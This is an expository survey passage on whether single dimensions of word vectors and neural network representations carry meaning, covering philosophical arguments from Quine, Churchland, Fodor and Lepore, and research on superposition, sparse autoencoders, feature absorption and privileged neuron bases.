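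The choice of training texts affects which concepts appear. Musil and Mareček trained one set of vectors mostly on news and found separate components for years, percentages and basketball scores, and another for the surnames of famous people called David. They concluded that the components reflect how information is organised in a particular collection and do not seem to be semantic primes like Wierzbicka's.

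## Can a single dimension have a meaning of its own?

People can name many of the axes that these methods produce, such as an axis for animals or for Italy. A name seems to give the meaning of one axis taken by itself. There is a general argument that no axis of a distributional model has such a meaning:

1. The content of a word's vector lies in its relations to other vectors, such as how close it is to them.
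2. Rotating the axes leaves these relations unchanged.
3. So nothing in the content favours one set of axes over another.
4. So a label on a single axis comes from the reader, not from the model.

For distances and cosines, the second step follows from algebra. The other steps depend on what meaning is, which philosophers were debating long before word2vec.

### Content as relations

*Vector-space models of semantic representation from a cognitive perspective* (Günther, Rinaldi and Marelli, 2019) gives a small invented table of co-occurrence counts. "Physician" occurs 4 times near "patient", 5 times near "hospital" and 3 times near "medicine". "Doctor" occurs 10, 10 and 7 times near the same words. The two words never occur near each other, yet their cosine is 0.995, a similarity that comes from their whole rows rather than from any single cell.

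Every axis of this table has a meaning, because it counts how often words occur near one known word. The argument therefore applies only after a method such as SVD or word2vec has replaced the counted contexts with new axes. Even in the table, "hospital" names a neighbouring word, which isn't necessarily part of what "doctor" means.

Erk, in *Towards a semantics for distributional representations*, asks what a point in a distributional space stands for when the dimensions are "typically uninterpretable symbols". Erk connects each word to mental concepts through its uses. In a sentence about risky stock trades, "bank" refers to the concept of a financial institution, but on its own the word could refer to several concepts. Erk represents a word as the set of its uses and measures how similar two such sets are. This account has no axes, so it fits the first step well.

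### Quine's rabbits

In *Word and Object* (1960), the philosopher W. V. Quine argued that even complete evidence of how people use words may not settle what each word means. He imagined a linguist who hears speakers of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The obvious translation is "rabbit", but "undetached rabbit part" also fits, because whenever a rabbit is present so are its parts, and anyone who points at the rabbit also points at a part of it. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but would first have to translate the word for "same", and a different translation of that word can make up for a different translation of "gavagai". Quine concluded that two translation manuals could fit everything the speakers are disposed to say and still disagree, and that no further fact would make one of them right.

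A matching change to the context vectors also compensates for rotating the word vectors. The two sets of axes are compatible, like maps of the same place with different grids. Readers start to disagree when one labels the axes "sea" and "sport", another labels an axis "water sports", and both claim to have found the parts that make up the meaning of "surfing".

Two words that always occur together pose a harder problem than rotation does, and one closer to Quine's own. Rotation preserves every difference between words in some combination of the axes. But "response" and "time" have identical rows in the Bellcore table, so no axis can separate them, and in this they resemble Quine's rabbits and rabbit parts. If both words were at the top of an axis, one reader might call it "reaction" and another "duration", and the table would support both labels equally. More text would usually separate the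 two words, since people also write about immune responses and the time of day. If two words never occurred apart, only evidence from outside the texts could distinguish them.

Connecting language to sensory evidence is known as grounding. Emerson (2020), in *What are the Goals of Distributional Semantics?*, describes several ways to do it, including looking for correlations between distributional features and sensory ones. If a dimension's values rose with the measured loudness of the things its words name, the label "loud" would rest on more than a reader's impression of the words that score highest on it. But Emerson points out that some distributional features may not correlate with any sensory feature, so some labels might not get this support.

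### Units without names

Smolensky gave a different reason for doubting labels in *On the Proper Treatment of Connectionism* (1988), a defence of modelling the mind with networks of simple units. In the networks that interested him most, a concept corresponds to a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns. The units represent something at what he called the subconceptual level, which is finer than the level of the concepts people have words for.

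Smolensky used coffee to illustrate how a network's pattern for a concept can depend on context. Subtracting the network's pattern for an empty cup from its pattern for a cup of coffee might leave features such as a hot brown liquid, a curved surface and contact with porcelain. These features represent coffee in a cup. Doing the same with a can of coffee would leave features of granules instead, so no single pattern represents coffee in every context.

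This objection doesn't depend on rotation. A unit may have a definite role in a network that no rotated axis could fill, and still have no ordinary name. Knowing which axes a network uses would therefore not guarantee that people could label them.

### Can two minds share a dimension?

The philosopher Paul Churchland proposed that concepts are positions in a space of neural activity, and that two people's concepts are similar if they occupy similar positions. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in 1992 that this presupposes that both people have the same space. Two spaces are the same only if their dimensions have the same meanings, so the theory needs an account of sameness of meaning before it can compare two people's concepts.

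Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, asked three questions about the dimensions:

- What determines which properties serve as dimensions? One could locate the typical apple in a space of colours, or the typical red in a space of fruits.
- What makes a dimension's label true? If the concept of an apple gets its content partly from its position on a redness dimension, redness can't get its content from apples. A causal connection to red things might supply it. But then a causal connection to dogs could supply the content of the concept of a dog, and the space would be unnecessary.
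- How can we compare people whose dimensions differ? Someone who knows of Guadalajara may think of Nebraska as about a thousand miles away from it. Someone who has never heard of Guadalajara has no such dimension, and the theory does not determine how much this changes their concept of Nebraska.

Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, proposed comparing distances between points, which removes the need to match dimensions. They trained small networks to sort colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. The networks received the same 627 samples in four encodings, which Laakso and Cottrell compared to the sense organs of different species. One encoding gave twelve light measurements as decimals, and another gave them as binary digits. A third gave only the sample's number in a list ordered by colour.

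For each network, they calculated the distance between the internal activations for every pair of samples. They then measured the correlation between one network's distances and another's. Rotating, reflecting or uniformly enlarging a space does not affect this correlation, and the comparison works even if the two spaces have different numbers of dimensions.

Correlations between networks with the same encoding were above 0.87. Correlations across the three encodings based on the measurements were above 0.8, though two of these encodings were already almost equivalent. In a second experiment, networks with three to ten internal units had an average correlation of 0.93 when they used the same encoding. But the correlation between networks trained on measurements and those trained on list numbers was only about 0.3. Laakso and Cottrell attributed this low correlation mainly to shorter training.

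The experiment shows that one can compare spaces without interpreting their axes. It is weaker evidence that different minds will have similar concepts, because all the networks learned the same five categories. A network that sorts colours correctly will tend to place two reds closer together than a red and a blue.

Fodor and Lepore replied that the method compares the wrong spaces. An axis of a neural space measures how active one neuron is, while an axis of a semantic space measures how much of a property something has, so similar distances between brain states don't show that the meanings are similar. They also doubted that a position keeps its meaning when a space gains dimensions. Suppose two people agree on how hard, dark and heavy rocks are, but one also believes that rocks are more alive than turtles. Their concepts of a rock match on three dimensions, but it seems wrong to call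 the concepts similar.

A good measure of similarity would not be enough for Fodor and Lepore either. Being in a coma on one's deathbed is similar to being dead, but "Nixon is dead" is false if Nixon is only in a coma.

Churchland (2007), in *Neurosemantics*, went further in the other direction and gave up labels on the points as well as on the axes. He imagined two networks that recognise the faces of four families. In each network, the typical faces of the families are four points, which form the corners of a solid with unequal edges. If the two solids have the same shape, one can lay the longest edge of one along the longest edge of the other, try both directions, and turn one solid until all the corners coincide (after reflecting it, if necessary). Each corner then has a partner, although nobody has said which family it stands for. For solids that do not match exactly, Churchland compared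 the length *d* of each edge with the length *d*′ of its partner:

$$\text{similarity}=1-\text{average of }\frac{|d-d'|}{d+d'}$$

Lengths of 4 and 6 contribute 0.2 to the average, and equal lengths contribute nothing.

The method fails if the solid is symmetrical, because the corners then line up in more than one way. Churchland compared this to a drawing of a bearded man that shows the same face when turned upside down, with the hair becoming the beard. He accepted that such cases would be a form of translational indeterminacy, but thought them very unlikely in a large trained network.

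Fodor and Lepore disagree with Churchland about what a theory of meaning should explain. For Fodor and Lepore, it must explain what a concept refers to, and distances between concepts in someone's head cannot do that. For Churchland, a concept's meaning is how it portrays the world, which depends on its place among other concepts and may be inaccurate. His view fits distributional vectors more naturally, since a corpus contains words but not the things they refer to. But he keeps concepts comparable across spaces by giving up shared dimensions, and he wrote that two spaces "typically" have no axes in common.

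### Starting with the dimensions

In *Conceptual Spaces* (2000), Peter Gärdenfors starts with quality dimensions, such as temperature, weight, pitch and brightness, which have a meaning before any concept is placed on them. Some are innate and others come from learning or culture. A property such as "red" is a region of the space of colours, and a concept such as "apple" combines regions for colour, shape, taste and so on. As Emerson explains, a region also determines reference, because the concept refers to whatever falls inside it.

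Gärdenfors proposed that natural properties are convex regions, which means, for example, that anything between two reds is also red. But a convex region stays convex after any rotation, so we could not recover the original dimensions from the regions alone.

Gärdenfors's dimensions can also matter when people judge how different two objects are. Psychologists have found that when people can attend to properties separately, as with size and brightness, they often add up the differences on each dimension. If two objects differ by 1 in size and by 1 in brightness, their distance is 2. After the axes turn by 45 degrees, the objects differ by about 1.41 on one axis and 0 on the other, so their distance is about 1.41. The second step of the argument therefore fails for such judgments, because rotation changes the relations between objects. But rotation doesn't change cosines or ordinary straight-line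 distances, which are what people usually compute from word vectors. Word vectors are also built from words in texts rather than from qualities, so Gärdenfors's reason for giving each dimension a meaning does not apply to them.

### Do different models arrive at the same geometry?

In *Representational Similarity Analysis*, Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) recommended comparing whole geometries in neuroscience too, where it is hard to match a model's units with individual cells or with the small regions that brain scans measure.

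*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name alludes to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things. Here the shadows are the training images and texts.

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis concerns the distances between vectors, not their individual axes. Huh and colleagues describe each network by the dot products between its vectors for different inputs. To compare language models with vision models, they took captioned pictures from Wikipedia and measured how much each caption's nearest neighbours in a language model overlapped with the matching picture's nearest neighbours in a vision model. The overlap was greater for language models that were better at predicting text. Among 78 vision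 models, those that did well on more tasks were more similar to one another.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) later found that part of the reported convergence came from how it was measured. Some popular scores rise with the number of dimensions, even when the two sets of vectors are unrelated. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deeper models more chances of a high score by luck.

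Gröger and colleagues corrected for both problems by shuffling the pairs, so that pictures no longer belonged to their captions, and repeating the whole comparison many times. If 95% of the shuffled scores are below 0.6, for example, a real score of 0.7 becomes

$$\frac{0.7-0.6}{1-0.6}=0.25$$

Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of a language model and a vision model, using 1,024 captioned pictures. One widely used score, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares all the similarities in two spaces at once. Its correlation with the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction, while the correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. More capable language models therefore share more nearest neighbours with the vision models, but there is little evidence that their distances match more closely. Gröger and colleagues call this the Aristotelian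 representation hypothesis.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that untrained language models had a higher CKA similarity score with one another (0.864) than trained ones did (0.612). Much of the similarity can therefore come from the networks' design rather than from what they learned. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues also warn that comparing similarity structures can mislead researchers about whether two systems work in the same way.

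*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) revives Fodor and Lepore's objection. It argues that the Platonic hypothesis lacks an adequate criterion for what fixes a representation's content, so a spurious correlation could pass for real representation. Agreement between two models' geometries can't supply that criterion, because both models might have learned the same accidental pattern.

### Shared geometry without shared axes

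*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies something like Churchland's unlabelled matching on a large scale. Its program, vec2vec, translates one model's text vectors into another's without any examples of the same text encoded by both. It learned from one model's vectors for a million short texts and the other model's vectors for a million different ones.

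The program converts both kinds of vector into a common space and back out. A second network is trained to distinguish translated vectors from real ones, and the translator is trained to make this difficult. The translator must also return a vector close to the original when it translates one to the other space and back, and it must keep the dot products between vectors about the same.

Jha and colleagues tested each translated vector by checking whether the nearest of 8,192 candidates was the right one. For five text models, it was 82 to 100% of the time. The cosines between translated and true vectors were 0.74 to 0.92, but these are much weaker evidence, because a simpler method that could see the candidates reached 0.85 for one pair of models while almost never finding the right text. Results were much less reliable on medical records, where the success rate for some pairs of models was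 close to zero. Training was also unstable, so they kept the best of several attempts.

They also compared the vectors without translating them. All five models use 768 numbers, so their vectors can be compared position by position. For models built on different networks, the average cosine between two models' vectors for the same text was between −0.03 and 0.04, about what a random rotation would typically give. Yet vec2vec could translate between these models, so their spaces share a great deal of structure even though their axes do not line up.

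The exceptions were three models built on BERT. Their untranslated vectors had cosines of 0.38 to 0.68, and the nearest candidate was almost always the right one. The models probably inherited similar axes from BERT. Axes can therefore match because two models have a common origin, even if the axes don't stand for concepts.

Two models with exactly the same distances could have different axes, since one could be a rotated copy of the other. A rule that depends only on the geometry, such as choosing the directions of greatest variation, would find corresponding directions in both. But real models do not match exactly, and if two models match only in which items are neighbours, the rule may choose different directions in each. The success of vec2vec does not show that the spaces are rotated copies of each other, since the program can also bend and stretch them.

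### What could single out an axis

The relations between word vectors can favour some directions even if they don't depend on the choice of axes, so the third step of the argument against labels doesn't follow from the second. The distances between buildings in Manhattan don't depend on how we draw the axes of a map, but the streets still mark two directions. Similarly, the streaks that varimax is designed to find in a cloud of word vectors stay where they are when the axes turn.

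Only some of the components found by independent component analysis (ICA) reappeared reliably in Li and colleagues' repeated runs, so the cloud of vectors seems to determine some directions much better than others. These directions need not match the numbered axes of the original vectors, and the shape of the data along a direction is not enough to identify the concept it represents.

When a vector is part of a larger network, its meaning may depend partly on how later computation uses it, as well as on its similarity to other vectors. Suppose a program multiplies each number in a film review's vector by a weight, adds up the results, and recommends the film if the total is high. The weights define a direction, which has a role in the program whether or not anyone has labelled it. Rotating the vectors and the weights together leaves the total unchanged, so the role belongs to that direction,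 which may run across many axes. Individual axes become special only if the network operates on each number separately, for example by setting negative values to zero, which gives it a privileged basis. Word2vec has no such operation, so its individual axes have no special role.

The last step does not follow, because choosing a direction is different from describing it. A reader may choose any direction, but whether words further along it are more dangerous depends on the words. Both pairs of axes that Dodds and colleagues considered for their plane of ratings can therefore be accurate. An axis label is useful if it predicts where new words will fall, even though other axes would have worked as well.

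Such a label doesn't show how many concepts a space contains or which ones are basic. In the plane that Dodds and colleagues studied, one could accurately name many directions, but two are enough to locate every word.

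## Sparse autoencoders and the search for canonical units

Unlike the numbers in a word2vec vector, the neurons in a language model form a privileged basis, which makes them natural candidates for the model's basic concepts. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and the requests that browsers send to web servers. Findings like this led many researchers to look for concepts in directions that combine many neurons.

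### Three features in two dimensions

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) explored superposition as a possible cause of polysemantic neurons. A feature here is a property of the input, such as a floppy ear in a picture or a mention of Martin Luther King in a text. Superposition means storing more features than a space has dimensions, as overlapping directions. A network that stores more features than it has neurons cannot give each feature its own neuron.

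Suppose that a network has to store three features in two numbers. It can give them directions 120 degrees apart:

$$w_1=(1,\,0),\qquad w_2=(-0.5,\,0.87),\qquad w_3=(-0.5,\,-0.87)$$

When only the first feature is present, with a strength of 1, the stored vector is (1, 0). To read the features back, the network multiplies this vector by each direction, which gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The last two should be zero, and setting negative values to zero corrects them. When the first two features are both present, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so each of the two appears at half its strength. When all three are present, they cancel out.

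The scheme therefore works only if the features rarely occur together. If each appears independently in 5% of inputs, only about one in twenty inputs with at least one feature has more than one.

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress artificial features and then recover them. One experiment used two dimensions and five features of varying importance. When every feature was always present, the network kept only the two most important ones, at right angles to each other. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two opposite pairs. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Networks that did not set negative values to zero never stored more features than they had dimensions.

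Larger spaces have room for far more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. But Elhage and colleagues used synthetic features in their experiments, and they thought it very unclear how much would carry over to real networks.

Polysemantic neurons alone don't prove superposition, because they can also arise without it. Bricken and colleagues imagined a network with one neuron that is either on or off and four equally common situations, each followed by a different word. If the neuron turns on for only one situation, the network has to guess among three words whenever the neuron is off, and its average prediction error is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron turns on for two situations, the network always guesses between two words, and the error is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic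 neuron, even though no directions overlap. Researchers still dispute how much language models rely on superposition.

### Rebuilding activations from a few directions

If a network does store features as overlapping directions, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) might recover them from its activations. An SAE is itself a small network, with an encoder and a decoder:

$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}\,f+b_{\text{dec}}$$

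Here *x* is an activation vector from the language model, and *f* has one number for each of the SAE's units. ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each column of the decoder table is one unit's direction, so the rebuilt vector is a sum of directions, weighted by how active their units are, plus a constant. Training minimises the average over many activation vectors of

$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i$$

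The first term is the error in rebuilding the vector, and the second is a penalty that keeps most units at zero. The directions usually have a fixed length of 1, so that training cannot reduce the penalty just by lengthening them and shrinking the activations. A common variant, the TopK SAE, has no penalty and keeps only the *k* most active units for each input. In the example with three features, an SAE that uses the three directions in both encoder and decoder turns (1, 0) into the activations 1, 0 and 0, and rebuilds the vector exactly.

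Faruqui and colleagues minimised almost the same two terms to make word vectors sparse, and SPINE was already a small autoencoder. TopK's limit on active units resembles the earlier limit of five atoms of discourse per word. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe SAEs as building directly on decades of sparse coding. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet that first appeared in 2024, traces the modern idea of superposition to work on word vectors by Arora and others.

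An SAE differs from older methods mainly in its encoder, which calculates a combination of directions for each vector in a single step, whereas older methods often search for the best one. An SAE can therefore process billions of vectors. Bricken and colleagues also worried that a more powerful search might find features that the language model cannot access. An SAE's encoder is about as simple as one of the model's own layers, which reduces that risk.

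### The Arabic script unit

Bricken and colleagues applied SAEs to a one-layer transformer, a very small version of the kind of network behind most language models. The layer they studied had 512 neurons. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 units on eight billion activation vectors, and examined one with 4,096 units most closely.

One of its units responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activated the unit and 98% of those that activated it strongly. Setting the unit to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic script, so the label "Arabic script" described the unit's effect on the model as well as what activated it. No neuron had the same role, and the one that correlated best with the unit responded to a mixture of non-English languages. An SAE trained on a second transformer, which had a different random initialization, contained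 a unit whose activations had a correlation of 0.91 with those of the first.

Bricken and colleagues chose this unit partly because it was easy to check. It did not respond to the Arabic prefix "al-" in five examples, where another unit for Arabic script was active instead.

They took no position on whether a model is fundamentally made of such features or the features are just a convenient description. The match between the two transformers suggested that the features were more than an accident of one model. Researchers also hoped that a large enough SAE would find all the true features, and dictionaries grew quickly. The largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had about 33.5 million units, according to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026).

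### Stitching and meta-SAEs

Leask and colleagues tested whether SAEs find canonical units, which by their definition must be unique, complete and atomic. They used eight SAEs, with 768 to 98,304 units, for the same layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model. To test completeness, they "stitched" units from a larger SAE into a smaller one:

1. For each unit in the larger SAE, they found the most similar direction in the smaller one.
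2. If the cosine was below 0.7, they called the unit novel and added it to the smaller SAE.
3. If the cosine was higher, they swapped the unit, together with any similar ones, for its counterparts in the smaller SAE.

Both the additions and the swaps reduced the average error. But adding a unit without removing its counterpart usually raised the error, because the SAE then counted the same information twice.

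Of the 1,536 units in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure", and its cosine similarity with the nearest directions in the smallest SAE was only about 0.3. Where this unit was active, the smallest SAE had an error of 3.29, compared with 2.52 for the second-smallest. The smallest SAE was therefore missing information as well as representing it more coarsely. Average error fell from 2.72 for the smallest SAE to 1.14 for the largest, and it was still falling at the last doubling in size.

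To test whether units are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, a "meta-SAE", on the 49,152 directions of a large SAE. The meta-SAE rebuilt these from 2,304 directions of its own, using about four at a time. The direction for "Einstein" combined units for scientists, famous people, space, German, electricity and words that begin with a capital E. The direction for "Android", the operating system, combined units for mobile phones, operating systems and, less obviously, Californian cities.

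The language model GPT-4o mini then received descriptions of the parts and picked the original unit's description from five options. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-SAE's directions also closely resembled those of an ordinary SAE of similar size. Large SAEs therefore seem to combine units that smaller ones keep separate, as in the "blue square" example.

The parts explained only 55% of the variance in the original directions, so "Einstein" may include something they don't capture. The test also covered only the SAE's directions, so it doesn't show whether the language model itself builds "Einstein" from "scientist" and "German". The results show that the large SAE's units are not atomic, but the meta-SAE's units may not be either, since it is also an SAE.

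### Splitting and absorption

A broad unit in a small SAE often becomes several narrower ones in a larger SAE. Researchers call this feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues found a unit for base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters. In a larger SAE, it split into units for letters, for digits and for encoded text. This might suggest that the language model has no general concept of base64.

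*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) showed that the training objective alone can explain the split. In a dictionary that minimises the objective, no unit can be active only when another is active. A unit for base64 therefore cannot coexist with one for digits in base64, even if the language model has both concepts. Dorrell also found that as the dictionary becomes very large, it keeps dividing the data until every distinct direction in them has its own unit, so making an SAE larger will not lead to a natural stopping point.

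Absorption is a related problem, in which a unit for a general concept fails to activate in some cases where the concept applies. Suppose that one direction stands for "begins with S" and another, at right angles to it, for whatever is specific to the word "short". Both have length 1, and the activation for "short" is their sum. An SAE with a unit for each direction would give both units a value of 1, for a penalty of 2*λ*. But the second unit's direction could point along the sum, whose length is √2. That unit alone would rebuild the activation exactly, with a penalty of about 1.41*λ*. Training that lowers the penalty can therefore produce a general unit that responds to every word that begins with S except "short".

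Shi and colleagues describe a case of this kind that David Chanin and colleagues found in the language model Gemma 2 2B. A unit for words beginning with S was fairly accurate but did not respond to "short". A unit specific to that word was active instead and had absorbed the information about its spelling. When Chanin's team set this second unit to zero, the model's preference for S as the word's first letter fell sharply, while removing any other unit had little effect. The sharp fall no longer occurred once they had removed the part of the second unit's direction that represented "begins with S".

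Across many SAEs, absorption affected up to about 35% of cases on average and was more common in larger and sparser ones. These rates depend on thresholds the researchers chose and concern only first letters, but they still show a general difficulty with labels. The top examples of the general unit would all begin with S, so a reader would have no reason to suspect the exceptions.

### Same data, different random start

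Paulo and Belrose also tested uniqueness, in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025). They trained SAEs on the same activations and changed only the random seed, which sets the starting values for training. Since the order of the units is arbitrary, they matched units across SAEs with a standard algorithm that finds the one-to-one pairing with the greatest total similarity. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026), which follows their approach, counts a unit as shared only if the encoder and decoder both pair it with the same unit, each with a cosine similarity above 0.7.

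*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports that SAEs with about 131,000 units, trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B with different random seeds, shared only 30% of their units. The overlap was greater for smaller SAEs and for smaller language models. TopK SAEs depended more on the seed than SAEs trained with a sparsity penalty did, even when equally few units were active. The paper concludes that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, not a universal list of the features a model uses.

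Leask and colleagues had found much better agreement between two SAEs with 3,072 units each. For 94% of the units in one SAE, the other contained a unit whose direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Their SAEs were far smaller, and they compared only decoder directions, without requiring a one-to-one pairing.

The units that fail to reappear may also matter less. According to Shi and colleagues, Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) found that stable units carried most of the information needed to rebuild activations and predict text. Unstable units had weak effects and mostly responded to rare patterns of spelling or form. Yet they lay largely in subspaces that did reappear from run to run. The data seem to determine these subspaces but not their axes, as with rotated word vectors.

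*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared SAEs trained on fewer tokens with one trained on 500 million. Even small amounts of data were enough to match it on several measures, but similar scores do not guarantee that the SAEs contain the same features.

### Scores that untrained models can reach

If SAE units represent concepts that a language model has learned, an SAE for an untrained model should do much worse. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs for trained and untrained versions of Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For the untrained versions, they replaced the models' weights with random numbers and trained SAEs on the resulting activations. Another language model wrote a description of each unit, then used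 it to judge whether marked tokens activated that unit.

In many settings, the scores for trained and random models were similar, especially for the larger models. The SAEs also reconstructed activations from both about equally well. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred, and the description scores fell almost to chance.

A random network still converts the same word into the same vector, so an SAE can find a unit for that word, and "responds to the word *short*" is an easy description to get right. Heap and colleagues did find that random and trained models differed in how many different tokens activated each unit. Most units in random models responded to one or a few tokens, while the later layers of trained models had units that responded to a wider range, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. A good description score therefore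 shows that a unit is readable, but the concept may come from the text rather than from anything the model learned.

The difference between trained and random models was much clearer in chess, where the facts to recover are known. In a study that Shi and colleagues describe, the best SAEs for a trained model scored 0.85 on reconstructing the board, compared with 0.01 for a random model. But a simple classifier trained on labelled positions scored 0.98, so the SAEs missed information that the model contained.

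An SAE can also reconstruct its data well without finding the right directions. Korznikov and colleagues (2026) created artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space. Two common types of SAE explained about 67% of the variance but closely matched only three of the true directions. TopK SAEs found 99.9% of the directions in the same test. When some features were much more common than others, as they are in language, the types tested recovered between 7% and 43% of the directions.

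Researchers often compare SAEs using SAEBench, a set of eight measures. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audits six of them and advises against using two. The first tests whether switching off some units can remove a misleading cue from a classifier, and the second tests whether switching off the units for one concept leaves classifiers for other concepts unaffected. On artificial data, the first measure ranked 11 of 35 trained SAEs above a dictionary with the true directions and exactly the right activations. Chanin also found that the remaining measures were noisier than researchers had assumed, and that even the most reliable one was poor at distinguishing variants of the same type of SAE. Small differences in these scores are therefore weak evidence that a new type of SAE is closer to the true features.

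### Making the units reproducible

One response to these problems is to change SAEs so that different runs agree. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, call an SAE nearly identifiable if two independent runs on unlimited data must give nearly the same directions and nearly the same activations for each input, apart from the units' order and sign. The definition needs both conditions because matching directions do not guarantee matching activations. The researchers proved that some dictionaries allow more than one equally good sparse description of the same vectors. The earlier example of north, east and north-east arrows has this problem if a description may use two arrows.

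They made three changes to the TopK SAE:

- Units can take negative values, so that one unit can cover a direction and its opposite.
- A penalty keeps directions that are likely to be active together close to right angles.
- The encoder refines its answer over five steps.

They proved that runs will nearly agree if the rebuilding error is low, directions that occur together are distinct enough, and the data contain sufficiently varied combinations of features. These conditions resemble those in the theorem of Peng and colleagues. Nelson and colleagues then tested the changes on artificial data and on activations from Pythia. In this table, "directions" is the average cosine between paired directions from two runs. "Active units" is the share of the units active in either run that were active in both:

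| Version | Artificial: directions | Artificial: active units | Pythia: directions | Pythia: active units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.61 | 11% | 0.81 | 40% |
| with negative values | 0.94 | 49% | 0.87 | 63% |
| and the penalty | 0.93 | 49% | 0.86 | 53% |
| and the five-step encoder | over 0.99 | over 99% | 0.80 | 38% |

With all three changes, the runs on artificial data agreed almost perfectly. On Pythia's activations, allowing negative values helped most. Runs of the full version agreed slightly less than runs of the ordinary TopK SAE on both measures in the table, but their activations differed by smaller amounts.

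Nelson and colleagues suspect that the training procedure fails to find the best solution for the full version. Alternatively, the artificial data were sums of a few directions, and real activations may not be. Even perfect agreement between two runs would show only that the units are unique, not that they are atomic or meaningful.

### Different dictionaries for different purposes

Leask and colleagues recommend trying SAEs of several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. The SAEBench results that Shi and colleagues summarise give this some support. Increasing the number of units from about 4,000 to 65,000 improved reconstruction and description scores in every type of SAE, but made absorption worse in all but one. A researcher who wants an overview of a model's topics might therefore choose a small SAE, while one who wants to find a unit for a rare chemical element might need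 a large one.

An SAE may not be the best tool if the researcher already knows which concept to look for. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) compared SAE units with a standard classifier trained directly on a model's activations. The standard classifier was better on average, even with small, unbalanced or mislabelled sets of examples, where a ready-made set of concepts ought to help most. SAEs can also suggest concepts that nobody thought to look for, which this comparison did not measure.

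Under this pragmatic approach, a dictionary can be useful without being canonical. Leask and colleagues leave open whether canonical units exist, and suggest that finding them would require a different method.

### Circles and other shapes

SAEs are also built on the assumption that each concept is a single direction, present to a greater or lesser degree. Joshua Engels and colleagues found what seem to be exceptions, which Shi and colleagues review. In GPT-2 Small and Mistral 7B, the days of the week lie around a circle in a plane, as do the months, so it takes two numbers to locate a day or a month.

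To test whether the circles matter, Engels and colleagues took activations from one prompt and inserted them while the model processed another. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, transferring only the part in the circle's plane had most of the effect of transferring the whole layer. This shows that the plane carries the relevant information, but not that the model calculates with the circle. GPT-2 Small also has clear circles, yet it correctly answered only 8 of 49 questions about days and 10 of 144 about months. Prieto and colleagues (2026) showed that compressing twelve correlated features, each with its own direction, can produce a similar circle, so the months may be twelve overlapping directions.

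If a concept is a circle, an SAE can only cover it with units that each respond to a part of it. Bhalla and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in Llama 3.1 8B for several curved arrangements, using five types of SAE. The SAEs needed far more units to describe each arrangement than it had dimensions. For calendar years, most of the SAEs had some units for the last digit and others for the decade. Each unit can have an accurate label, such as "the 1980s", but the order of the years appears only when the units are viewed together. A larger SAE can also divide the same curve into shorter pieces, so the number of units depends on the size of the dictionary as well as on the concept.

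## Individual neurons as a basis

The units of a sparse autoencoder depend on its size and random initialization, whereas the neurons of a trained network are fixed. For years this advantage seemed to be of little use, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Bricken and colleagues concluded that neurons are not a natural unit for understanding a network. In 2026, several groups returned to neurons and found them easier to describe than earlier work had suggested.

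### Why a neuron's axis is privileged

In latent semantic analysis, rotating the axes of the word and title vectors together doesn't change the table they reproduce. The axes defined by neurons can't be rotated this way, because the network applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately.

Suppose two neurons receive the values 1 and −1, and their activation function sets negative values to zero, giving (1, 0). If we first rotate the axes by 45 degrees so that one of them points along the input, the input becomes (1.41, 0), which the function leaves unchanged. Rotating the axes back then gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). The rotated network computes something different, and no adjustment to the later weights can correct this for every input. In this example, later weights can correct only for reordering or rescaling the neurons.

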